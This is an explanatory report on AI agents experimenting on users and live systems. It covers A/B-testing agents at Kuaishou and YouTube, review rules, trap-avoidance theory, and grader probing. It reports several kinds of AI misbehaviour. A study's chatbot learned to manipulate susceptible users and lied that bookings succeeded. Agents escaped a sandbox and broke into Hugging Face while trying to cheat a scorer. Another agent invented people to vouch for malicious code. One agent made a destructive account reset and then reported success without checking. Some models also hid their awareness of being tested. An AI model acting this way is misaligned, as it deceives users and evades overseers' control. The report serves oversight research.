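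Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. In between, the agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for a human team. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 reach viewers. In one case, the agents tuned four settings of the reward with no offline score, so they could learn whether a setting was bad only by trying it on viewers.

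At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, an agent tunes how the app recommends products for sale. According to *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the agent searches a library of past experiments, writes a new strategy and revises it in response to scores from language-model judges. It then tests the strategy on 10% of live traffic, against a control group of the same size, and uses the result to choose the next strategy. People review each strategy before launch only for risks to the system, and they don't change it or judge its benefits.

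The agent scores each finished experiment with

U = Σ wⱼ · ρⱼ · Δyⱼ − λ · Σ wₖ · max(0, −ρₖ · Δyₖ).

The first sum covers the metrics the company wants to raise, and the second covers only losses on the guardrails, with λ setting how heavily they count. Δy is the change in a metric, w is its importance, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the confidence in the measurement.

Under this score, a large enough sales gain can outweigh a guardrail loss. The agent treats guardrails as hard limits before launch, but it has only predictions then. The factor ρ is a bigger concern, because it shrinks a loss when the evidence for it is weak. Suppose λ and all the weights are 1, sales rise by 3%, measured with full confidence, and a guardrail falls by 2%. The score is 1 if confidence in the fall is also full, but 2.5 if it is only 0.25. A cautious rule would instead assume the worst loss consistent with the data.

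Over eight days the agent tried five strategies, and the last raised the value of goods sold by 4.829% (interval 2.38% to 7.27%). Human experts had spent 14 days on the same problem and achieved 2.679% (−0.22% to 5.58%). The agent was faster, but its advantage in sales is uncertain. The difference is 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of 3.8 either way if the two results are independent.

### What the companies did not measure

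Kuaishou's four guardrails are watch time, live-stream sales, and sales and orders across the platform. All four rose under the final strategy, but every interval includes zero. This matters less for guardrails, which are meant to rule out losses, and these intervals rule out losses of more than about 0.43%.

The problem is that all four metrics measure business results. None would necessarily fall if people bought things they later regretted, and watch time would rise if people stayed up too late watching. Sales value rose by 4.8% but the number of orders rose by only about 1.1%, so if both figures cover the same purchases, the average order became about 3.7% more expensive. Customers may have found better products, or they may have spent more than they meant to. Returns, complaints or a short survey could help show which, but Jiang and colleagues report none of these.

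YouTube's results are even harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues don't name the two metrics they report. They describe the goal as long-term user satisfaction, and survey responses are among the roughly 100 signals available for building a reward. But they give no survey results for any change, so an outsider can't tell whether viewers were happier or only stayed longer.

Even a good measure of users' interests can miss harm to a few of them. Suppose a change makes 2% of users 30% worse off and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by only 0.6%, so a guardrail that allows drops of up to 1% wouldn't block the change.

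### When agents recruit their own subjects

An agent doesn't need a platform to experiment on people. The AI Village project gives several agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat. In 2025 its organisers asked the agents to design, run and write up a study with human subjects. The agents, all since overtaken by newer models, decided to study how far people trust AI recommendations. Tekofsky recounts how the study went in *Research Robots*.

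The original design had 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, or 1.4 people per condition. The organisers worried that the study would mislead people by promising money, confidentiality and ethics approval that the agents didn't have. They sent three messages to prevent this, and the agents switched to a simpler online survey. GPT-5 separately drafted a survey that promised payment and referred to an ethics review board, neither of which existed, but it never sent the draft to anyone.

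The agents recruited 39 people but mistakenly left out the experimental condition. Everyone answered the same survey, which included a question about their feelings towards the last digit of their birth year. With no groups to compare, the results couldn't answer the research question, so the participants' time produced very little benefit.

A current agent would probably remember the condition, but the false promises would be just as serious. A competent study with an invented ethics board may well be worse, because more people would believe it. The organisers could intervene because they were reading the agents' work as it happened. Anyone who approves such a study should check every promise in the invitation, including who will pay, which board gave approval and who will see the answers.

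### How user feedback rewards finding the susceptible

An agent that earns reward from people's reactions has a reason to find out who is easy to influence. Suppose a chatbot gets a point for every thumbs-up and can either give honest advice or flatter the user. Among ordinary users, 80% give a thumbs-up to honest advice and 10% to flattery. Among the 2% of users who are susceptible, 30% give a thumbs-up to honest advice and 90% to flattery.

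A chatbot earns 0.790 points per conversation if it gives every user honest advice, and 0.116 if it flatters every user. If it can identify the susceptible users and flatters only them, it earns 0.802. The value of information about a user's type is therefore only 0.012 points per conversation, so a probing question that reveals the type is worth asking if it lowers the reward by less than that.

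Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this kind of targeting. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges, such as wanting to take drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of these urges, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else proper advice. It recognised the 2% from cues in their background, even when the researchers didn't describe them as gullible. The model did not run tests to find susceptible users, so active probing is only a prediction from the arithmetic above.

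The safeguards tested were unreliable. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In another setting, where a booking tool kept failing, the chatbot had learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

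Standard tests did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations like those the model trained on, because the targeted behaviour appears there.

The users were simulated and the models were small, so the size of the effect in real services is unknown. Williams and colleagues cite related evidence from a 2024 study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback led models to mislead the people rating their answers to factual and coding questions.

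A recommender that learns from purchases or viewing has a similar incentive and usually much more information about each person. The results from YouTube and Kuaishou don't show that their systems target susceptible users, but neither company reports results for separate groups of users, where such targeting would appear.

### Which rules apply

A university scientist who wanted to run tests like these would normally need approval from an institutional review board, which can also reject a study or require changes. The main US regulation, the Common Rule, requires this review for research involving people, and defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Researchers must usually get informed consent as well.

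Company A/B tests mostly escape review by institutional review boards (IRBs). Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues explain in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (2023) that the US requires this review as a condition of federal funding, so the requirement doesn't reach tests that companies pay for themselves. Companies can also argue that their tests don't meet the definition of research, since a shop that compares two checkout pages wants to know what sells in that shop, not to add to general knowledge. Academics can also avoid review by having a company partner run the experiment, which the legal scholar James Grimmelmann calls "IRB laundering".

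Some companies, including Microsoft and Meta, have set up their own review boards. Polonioli and colleagues doubt that these can be fully independent, but accept that outside boards may be too slow for online tests. They propose mixed boards whose internal members can decide alone if the outside members take too long. This is a sensible compromise as long as the company can't cause the delay itself.

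The European Union has specific rules for testing AI on people, though they cover few A/B tests. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* allows developers to test high-risk AI systems in real conditions before launch. The developer must submit a plan covering the methods, population, duration and monitoring. If the national authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the developer can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission. *Article 61* requires the developer to get participants' freely given, informed consent before the test begins, and to tell them how to ask for the system's decisions about them to be reversed or disregarded.

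Most tests by YouTube or an online shop fall outside these two articles. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not video or product recommendations in general. Article 60 also applies only before a system goes on the market. Separately, the Act bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban has applied since February 2025, and it covers approved tests too.

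The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. It extended Article 60 to AI in more regulated products, such as medical devices, and let member states allow tests of AI in others, such as machinery. It also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The testing and consent articles have applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so it isn't clear how the testing articles work in the meantime. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives August 2028 as the expected date for the whole Act to apply.

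Another change may matter more for very large online platforms. The European Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible under the Act for supervising AI built into them. Its supervision starts from the risk assessments and audits that a separate law on digital services already requires of these platforms. An auditor could use them to ask how experiments that agents choose affect users.

### Consent, and the case for testing anyway

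The best-known objection to secret testing is to a study Facebook published in 2014. For a week, Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, then counted the emotional words in what they wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used 0.1% fewer positive words. Polonioli and colleagues object that participants didn't know about the experiment, couldn't opt out and weren't told about its risks. Facebook's own board had approved the study, and users had consented only by accepting the terms of service. The small average effect is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't show what happened to users who were already depressed.

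Defenders of company testing reply that a company that forgoes a test still imposes a version on everyone, but chooses it by guesswork. Suppose a shop with a million customers is considering a new payment provider that would wrongly reject an extra 2% of payments. If every customer places one order, an immediate launch causes 20,000 extra wrongful rejections. A test on 10% of customers causes 2,000, and comparison with a control group reveals the problem, which the shop might otherwise blame on a busy week.

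This is a good argument against banning randomised tests, but it holds only if the company would otherwise have launched the change. An agent that generates 100 variants a week will produce many that nobody would have launched untested, and without a test, people would have kept the version they have. The argument also depends on the test measuring the harm. If the shop records only its revenue, the customers in the trial bear the risk and nobody learns how it affected them. Nor does the argument justify secrecy, since the shop can randomise payments and tell its customers that it is doing so.

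Medical researchers address part of this with the principle of equipoise, which permits a trial only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better for the participant. Polonioli and colleagues think a strict version would rule out too many A/B tests. In their softer version, a test becomes unfair when clear evidence already favours one option and most users wouldn't mind which one they got.

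This is easier to apply to agents that keep explicit probabilities, because an overseer can check the probability the agent assigns to each version being better for users. It is important that the probability is about users, because a company testing two prices may be quite unsure which one earns more, even though customers would certainly prefer the lower one.

Asking for consent has practical problems. People who had to answer 100 requests a week would soon agree without reading them, as they do with terms of service. Those who agreed might differ from those who refused, and telling them the hypothesis could change how they behave. Polonioli and colleagues still prefer explicit consent in general. Where it is impracticable and the risk is minimal, they would accept a general notice with the right to opt out at any time, or telling people afterwards.

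### A procedure for approving an experiment

An overseer should first assess the risk, judging it by the worst plausible outcome for a single participant. The table applies this to the online shop.

| Worst plausible effect on one person | Example | What participants get | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief inconvenience | Moving a button on the order page | A public list of tests and an opt-out | The responsible person, for all tests of this type |
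| A loss that the shop can make good | Using a different payment provider | Notice at checkout, an opt-out and compensation | The responsible person, for each test |
| Harm to mood, finances or health | Varying the pressure in messages to customers in debt | A request for explicit consent | A board that includes outsiders |
| Serious or irreversible harm | Withholding a safety warning to see who notices | No experiment | Nobody |

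An experiment should move down a row if it changes what the system is trying to achieve. Polonioli and colleagues consider tests that change a model's goal riskier than tests that tune the model towards the same goal. By that standard, a test in which YouTube's agents rewrite the reward needs closer review than one in which they adjust how the model learns. The overseer should also ask whether existing logs are enough to answer the question without experimenting on anyone.

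Participants should be able to find out that an agent chose the experiment, what it varies, when it ends and how to reach a person. The overseer should confirm that the operator can keep every promise the agent makes to participants. Opting out should be as easy as using the service and should not make the service worse.

Polonioli and colleagues recommend excluding vulnerable users from tests, as clinical trials do. But the company has to identify these users to exclude them, and an agent could use the same information to target them. A separate program should therefore apply the exclusion without showing the agent who is excluded. Because the test won't show how the change affects these users, the company should introduce it to them later and more slowly, with someone watching for complaints.

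One named person should be responsible for each experiment and have the power to refuse it. That person needs enough time to review it properly. Someone who reviews 100 experiments in a 40-hour week has at most 24 minutes for each. Approving harmless types of test as a group leaves more time for the rest, and if there is still too little, the agent should run fewer experiments. The reviewer should also judge the effect on users, which Kuaishou's experts are not asked to do.

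The last requirement is a stopping rule. The responsible person sets it before the first customer takes part, and the agent can't change it. Suppose 2% of payments normally fail, and the shop will not accept a rise of more than one percentage point. If both providers show the same failure rate after 1,000 payments each, the margin of error is about 1.2 points, so an unacceptable rise remains possible. After 5,000 payments each, the margin is about 0.55 points, which rules out such a rise.

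The agent should therefore expand the test only when the whole interval is within the limit, but stop it as soon as the best estimate is beyond the limit. At 1,000 payments each, this rule would stop about one harmless test in 18 by chance, which is a small drawback compared with the protection it gives customers. The test also needs a fixed end date, and any extension needs fresh approval, because the risks can change. Polonioli and colleagues give the example of a test that varies how much political news people see and then continues into an election.

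## Judging the danger of experiments on live systems

A stopping rule protects customers when harm builds up gradually, as it does with failed payments, but it can't help when the first trial does all the damage. Suppose the repair agent deletes an old table from the online shop's database and watches for errors to find out whether the shop still needs it. If the table held the only record of customers' refunds, the shop permanently loses that record.

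Trial and error is safe only when the learner can recover from its errors. Reinforcement learning researchers often study only ergodic environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) work out what happens to a thorough learner when there are states it cannot come back from.

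### Why a thorough agent meets every trap

The argument concerns agents with a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. In every environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward must approach the highest still available to it. The guarantee sounds modest because it sets no deadline and doesn't count past losses. An agent that has deleted a shop's refund records can still satisfy it by coming to earn as much reward as is possible without them.

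Cohen and colleagues first prove that, in any kind of situation that keeps coming up, such an agent must keep repeating every possible course of action without end. Suppose it gives up on one after ten tries. There is a possible environment that matches the real one exactly until the eleventh try and then gives the maximum reward forever, so the agent can't rule it out from what it has seen. If the agent were in that environment, giving up would keep its reward below the best available, which would break the guarantee. The same reasoning applies after any number of tries.

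Some courses of action may lead to a trap. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of setting it off, the chance of avoiding it in n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. So with probability 1, the agent eventually either falls into the trap or loses the ability to reach it. When the trap is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability incapacitated, because an agent with ordinary powers in the real world could destroy itself.

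The proof assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance, and that opportunities to set off the trap keep recurring. It also assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward that lasts forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. The existing agents with the guarantee try everything even without this last assumption. The result covers an infinite span of time, so it gives no estimate of when the accident will happen.

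Cohen and colleagues agree that a useful agent doesn't need the guarantee. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, even though this meant he could never rule out that he was missing a great deal.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs may choose to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives a reward of 1 from some unknown moment onwards, or never gives any. The agent starts out 50% sure that the second action will never give a reward and 25% sure that it already does. With future reward discounted by 0.9 per step, trying the second action at once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is 1 in 103. Another try is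 then worth at most 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops exploring.

Such an agent is careful only when it believes an action might do harm, so it will delete the old table if it is confident that the table is useless. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor, such as a human engineer. The more information Mentee expects from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and it hands over control less and less often.

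The operator still has to find a mentor who avoids the traps. Cohen and colleagues have a good reason for wanting the mentor to act rather than only veto the agent's ideas. An experienced engineer might never run some long, dangerous sequence of commands because it is unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

### Small risks, many times over

Small risks can add up to a large one over a limited number of actions. If each untried action has a probability p of doing lasting damage, and the risks are independent, the chance of such damage occurring at least once in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 100, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total risk for 100 actions down to 1%, the risk of each would have to be about 1 in 10,000. An operator would need to see about 30,000 comparable actions without lasting damage to be 95% confident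 that the risk is that low.

The 63% figure assumes the actions' risks are independent, which is rarely true in real systems. Suppose one shop in ten has no working backup. In that shop each action has a 10% chance of doing lasting damage, and in the other nine no action does any. An overseer who doesn't know whether the shop has a working backup would still put the risk of the first action at 1%. In the extreme case, every action depends on the same hidden fact, so either all of them do damage or none does.

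| How the 1% risks are related | Chance of at least one loss in 100 actions | Average losses if nobody stops the agent | Average losses when things go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 63% | 1 | 1.6 |
| One shop in ten has no backup | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| All or nothing | 1% | 1 | 100 |

Correlation makes a loss less likely but more severe. It also makes early results more informative. After 20 harmless actions, the chance that the shop has no backup falls from 10% to 1.3%. After a single loss, it is certain that the shop has no backup, and the agent should stop. If the risks were independent, neither result would change the estimated risk of the next action.

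Running many agents in parallel removes much of this protection. A hundred agents that each take one action have the same 63% chance of causing at least one loss between them, but someone approving one agent sees a risk of only 1%. If they all act at once, nobody can stop them after the first loss, so a shop without a backup suffers ten losses on average where a cautious single agent would have caused one. Agents can also do damage together that none would do alone, such as by overloading a database with individually harmless queries.

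Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choice. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact with one another for at least four hours joined the attack on Hugging Face, described below. An overseer who assumed that each agent would decide independently would have badly underestimated the chance of a mass attack.

### Were the agents in the 2026 incidents experimenting?

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got out through a shared internal service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*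 (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. At OpenAI, heavy agent activity had knocked out the shared service on 4 July, before the attack, and agents later gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

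Much of this was persistence on tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The test had 198 such tasks out of 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. Many agents had concluded that their task was impossible and looked for a way to cheat.

But some agents also experimented deliberately, and METR documents several experiments in which an agent risked its own task to gain information for the group. In one case, an agent noticed that its virtual machine had crashed and restarted, and asked whether anyone could cause this on purpose. A second agent urged a third to try a method that might end the third agent's run. The third announced the test, ran it and never reported back. The others declared the loss permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

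After that, the agents were much more cautious about forcing restarts, because doing so had turned out to be riskier than it had seemed. Instead, they began to log the restarts that happened anyway, and eventually built a system to record them automatically. Their first conclusions from the new data were wrong, and one agent's confident prediction of the next wave of restarts failed.

Other experiments aimed to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents believed it would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. The version OpenAI used made no such check, a possibility their hypothesis space left out. They could have passed with an answer they had obtained within hours of first making contact, so the information they broke into Hugging Face to find could not have raised their scores.

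The break-in was mainly a search for information, while most of the experiments in which agents deliberately risked their own runs were on OpenAI's test equipment. METR used an AI system to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, and the system labelled 97 as wanting access to the scoring program or information about it. METR didn't check the labels in detail. The habit of probing may also have come from training. OpenAI found that agents increasingly inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training reinforced this behaviour.

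*Incident Report* (August 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a hacking test. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

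These agents appear to have been trying to solve the challenge they were given, as AISI concludes. Passages from its technical report quoted in Willison (2026) suggest that the agent in the most serious case mistook an unrelated project for part of the test. When people objected to the code, the agent defended it and tried other ways to win approval. Each new attempt revealed how people responded, but nothing published so far shows that the agent was trying to learn this. AISI had given some agents faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed.

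In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." That explains why the agents attacked something, but not why they picked targets outside the test, which is the behaviour an overseer of a repair agent needs to worry about.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat and control of their own virtual machines, and invited twenty researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks. The study provides little evidence of self-directed experiments, because people did most of the probing and the agents rarely acted on their own initiative, even when told to. However, two of its cases show how ordinary requests can lead to lasting or open-ended damage.

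In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for alternatives, proposed resetting the whole account, and went ahead after the researcher approved twice. The reset wiped the agent's own email setup, which the owner had to reinstall by hand, but left the secret message on the provider's server. The agent had asked for confirmation from someone with no authority over the account, and it reported success without checking the result.

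In the other case, a researcher asked an agent to keep updating a file and to watch whether it went out of date. The agent started two background programs with no end condition and said the job was complete. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent correctly listed the problems this would cause, but left the two programs running. The only harm Shapira and colleagues report is wasted computing. On a live service, a forgotten monitoring program that writes to the system it watches could do more damage than the experiment's findings would justify.

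### A triage for live systems

A reviewer sorting many proposed experiments can start with five questions. The table shows possible answers for the online shop.

| Question | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the operator undo it? | Someone has restored this setting before, within minutes | Nobody has tested the backup |
| How far can it reach? | One server, with permissions that cover only that server | A password or service that opens other systems |
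| What does it share? | A spare machine reserved for tests | A database that other work depends on |
| Who else could lose? | Only the operator | Customers, strangers or other companies |
| When would harm show? | Within minutes, on a measure someone is watching | At the end of the month, or when somebody complains |

The agent can run an experiment without review if the answer to every question is lower risk, but if any answer is higher risk, a person must examine the experiment first. The agent should not run an experiment on a live system if the damage would be permanent and would fall on outsiders, however informative the experiment would be.

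Undoing a change doesn't always undo the harm. Hugging Face could cancel stolen credentials, but if an intruder has read a private dataset, nobody can reverse that. A reviewer should also ask whether anyone has tested the recovery procedure, because an untested backup shouldn't count as a way to recover.

Reach depends on what the agent's permissions allow it to do, not only on what it says it will do. The shared service at OpenAI was meant to install software packages, but it had its own connection to the internet. The reviewer also needs to ask how many agents are using a shared resource, and should set a limit for all of them combined. Each agent's requests to the OpenAI service may have looked harmless, but together they caused an outage.

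An agent can harm outsiders even when its task is small. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and used it to remove a stranger from the list. The man moved up, so this would have counted as a success if the assistant had been judged only on how well it served him.

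The last question matters more for agents than for people because agents work faster. Suppose an agent runs 20 new experiments an hour, each with an independent 1% chance of lasting damage, and damage takes six hours to show. By the time the operator can see the first experiment's effect, the agent has run 120 more, and there is a 70% chance that at least one of those has also done lasting damage. The agent should wait until any damage would have shown before it runs another experiment of the same type, or run fewer at a time.

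The delay also depends on whether anyone is monitoring the agents. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and a team noticed some of the activity that month. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack came on 19 July, 54 days after the first breach. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of an alert, but by then the unauthorised actions had gone on for about three days. Ciaran Martin, who formerly led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in these incidents was a lack of monitoring.

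Deleting the shop's old table is dangerous on at least three of these questions. Deletion is permanent if there is no backup, customers would lose refunds, and nobody might notice until customers tried to claim them. Renaming the table would also show whether any program still uses it, and would take seconds to reverse. But refunds would fail in the meantime, so it is better to read the database's log to see which programs use the table. If a program needs the table only once a month, the agent has to read at least a month of the log. A later section covers approval schemes and formal methods for keeping an agent within safe actions.

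### What a sandbox can miss

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's actions should have no outside effect. It is the best place for risky trial and error, because the operator can throw away a copy of the system and make another. Suppose 1% of proposed actions would do lasting damage, and sandbox testing catches 90% of those. An action that passes the test then has about a 0.1% chance of doing lasting damage. Across 100 such actions, the chance that at least one does lasting damage is about 10%, compared with 63% for 100 untested actions.

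More testing in the same sandbox may not lower the risk further. A copy of the system with no connection to the payment provider will miss every fault that involves the provider, even after a thousand trials. Copies also tend to lack real customers, full-sized databases and the load from other agents. So the first live use of an action that passed in the sandbox should still be small, and someone should watch it.

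Sandboxes can also fail. OpenAI had tested its own, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown weaknesses in the package service. *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree*, from Science News Explores, describes three other cases, in which Anthropic's agents escaped because a company testing them had accidentally given them internet access. Sandboxes can also fail to isolate agents from each other. OpenAI's agents ran on separate machines, but they used a shared service to pass on what they had learned.

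An agent that mistakes a live system for a copy may do things it would otherwise avoid. AISI can't yet tell to what extent its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Even a well-founded belief that a system is simulated is a poor excuse for a harmful test. If an agent is 95% sure, the expected harm still exceeds the benefit whenever the harm to a real system would be more than 20 times the benefit. The next section covers the opposite mistake, in which an agent behaves well because it suspects a test.

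Tests can also exaggerate the danger. AISI and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that ordinary users' agents run with. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure was in some cases more than 100 times lower when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. So a reviewer should test the whole system the operator plans to run, including its permissions and monitoring, and repeat the test whenever any part of it changes.

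## Recognising when an agent is testing its evaluators

If an agent learns from an experiment how its evaluator works, the experiment can be dangerous even when it uses few resources, is reversible and is confined to a spare machine. Training on reward can give an agent an incentive to seek this knowledge, even if the trainer never intended it.

### What it is worth to know the grader

Suppose a trainer uses two graders for the agent that repairs online shops, and each is equally likely to score a given repair. The strict grader checks whether the agent fixed the cause of the fault, and the lenient one checks only whether orders go through. A full repair earns 0.8 points from either grader, rather than 1, because it takes a while. A quick patch that hides the fault for a day earns 1 point from the lenient grader and nothing from the strict one.

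An agent that can't tell which grader is present should make the full repair, which earns 0.8, because a patch earns only 0.5 on average. If it finds out first, it can patch for the lenient grader and repair for the strict one, which earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Knowing the grader therefore adds 0.1 points, and the agent benefits from any probe that lowers its score by less than that. The operator loses much more than the agent gains, because half of all faults now get a patch instead of a full repair.

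If p is the probability that the grader is lenient, the value to the agent of learning which grader is in use is 0.2p when p is at most 0.8, and 0.8(1 − p) above that. It is highest, at 0.16, when p is 0.8, where the agent has no preference between patching and repairing. It is zero when the agent already knows the grader, or when the same action is best under both. A trainer who makes sure that no grader rewards a patch removes the incentive to find out, without having to hide anything.

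A clue about which grader will score a job has to be quite reliable to be useful. In the same example with p at 0.5, a clue that is right 90% of the time raises the agent's average score by 0.05 points. One that is right 80% of the time adds nothing, because even when it points to the lenient grader, a patch earns no more on average than a repair. But the agent can reuse what it learns about a grader. If the same grader will score its next 100 jobs and the agent will remember which grader it is, knowing this adds 10 points on average, so the agent could spoil a dozen jobs to find out and still end up with a higher total score.

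Such an incentive doesn't always lead to probing. If one grader scores every training episode, training can build that grader's preferences into the agent's weights, so the agent doesn't need to probe for them. If the graders vary but the task's wording reveals which one is present, the agent can identify the grader by reading the task. Testing the evaluator helps the agent when graders differ in ways it can't read from the task and it gets the result in time to use it.

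### Asking the designer openly

Operators want agents to learn some things about how people will judge their work. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes an agent that asks for this information openly. An engineer designing a self-driving car typically writes a reward that works in a few traffic situations, later finds another situation where it causes bad driving, and revises the reward. The agent speeds up this process by suggesting which situation the engineer should look at next.

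The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and not as the final word. It assumes that a designer who really wants w* will write the reward w with a probability proportional to

exp(β · Σ R(w*, driving that w produces)),

where the sum covers only the situations the designer has considered, R measures how good the driving is by the standard of w*, and β is how reliably the designer chooses. The written reward therefore says little about other situations. For each new situation M, the agent computes

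f(M) = H(w* | answers so far) − average of H(w* | answers so far and the answer for M),

and shows the designer the situation with the highest value. This is expected information gain, with the designer's wishes as the hypothesis space and a traffic situation as the experiment.

He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own university, who wrote rewards for a simplified driving simulator. Rewards written with the agent's help led to fewer collisions, off-road driving and other violations in new situations than rewards written when a program picked situations at random or by difficulty. Some of the informative situations looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the car crashed. The study was small, but it suggests that well-chosen questions can reveal flaws that a list of hard cases would miss.

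In this method, the designer sees every question and can correct the reward in response. An agent that covertly probes a grader may learn what the grader misses without the people who could fix the flaw finding out. In the shop case, the agent could ask the operator, "Do you want me to fix the cause, or only to get orders through?" The operator can answer "the cause" whichever grader is present, and the agent then has no excuse for treating the lenient grader's standard as the goal.

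Even open questions can be biased. An agent that chose questions based on the reward it expected might ask only about cases where the designer was likely to approve. He and Dragan avoid this by scoring questions only on what they reveal about the designer's wishes. The overseer of a less carefully built agent should also consider what the agent isn't asking about.

### What agents believe about tests

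Evaluation awareness means that an agent recognises it is in a test, or acts on the belief that it is. Researchers have measured this awareness more often than the steps agents take to confirm that they are being tested.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models, all since replaced, act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, and searched the transcripts for any mention of a test. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 17.1% of cases with reasoning switched on and 12.7% without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 36.3% and 26.5%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. A mention doesn't necessarily mean that a model believed it was being tested, since models often raised the possibility and then treated the task as real.

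A model may suspect it is being tested because of the task or its unrealistic surroundings. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues took real coding tasks from their institute's staff and reran them in the simulation. The models could barely tell the reruns from the originals. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could still recognise the sabotage tests, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive.

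If a task makes an agent suspect that it is being tested, this distorts the results less when the same task would make it equally suspicious in real use. Suppose an agent makes a full repair when it suspects a test and only a patch when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 60% of tests and 60% of real jobs, the tests will accurately show how often customers get a full repair. If it is suspicious in 90% of tests but only 10% of real jobs, the tester will see full repairs 90% of the time, while customers will get them 10% of the time.

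Agents often misjudge what a test is for. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a simplified version of the conditions behind the Hugging Face incident and ran models 64 times in each of four situations. When agents suspected a test, their most common guess was that it checked whether they would make up an answer to an impossible task, followed by a test of capability. They rarely suspected its actual purpose, which was to test whether they would misbehave.

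In 47 of 64 runs of one of the four situations, the model GLM 5.2 expressed concern about making up data, but it expressed concern about hacking in only 2. It may object more strongly to fabrication, or it may be careful mainly where it expects a grader to check. We can't tell which from its statements alone. Forkast reports that in about 70% of one set of samples, a model trying to game its test was completely wrong about what the test measured. Such errors suggest that the agents were guessing from how the task looked, since a successful experiment on the evaluator should have corrected some of them.

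A model that stops mentioning tests may still be aware of them. GPT-5.6 Sol talked about being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the newer model may be less aware of tests, or it may be aware but have learned not to say so.

### Siding with the grader

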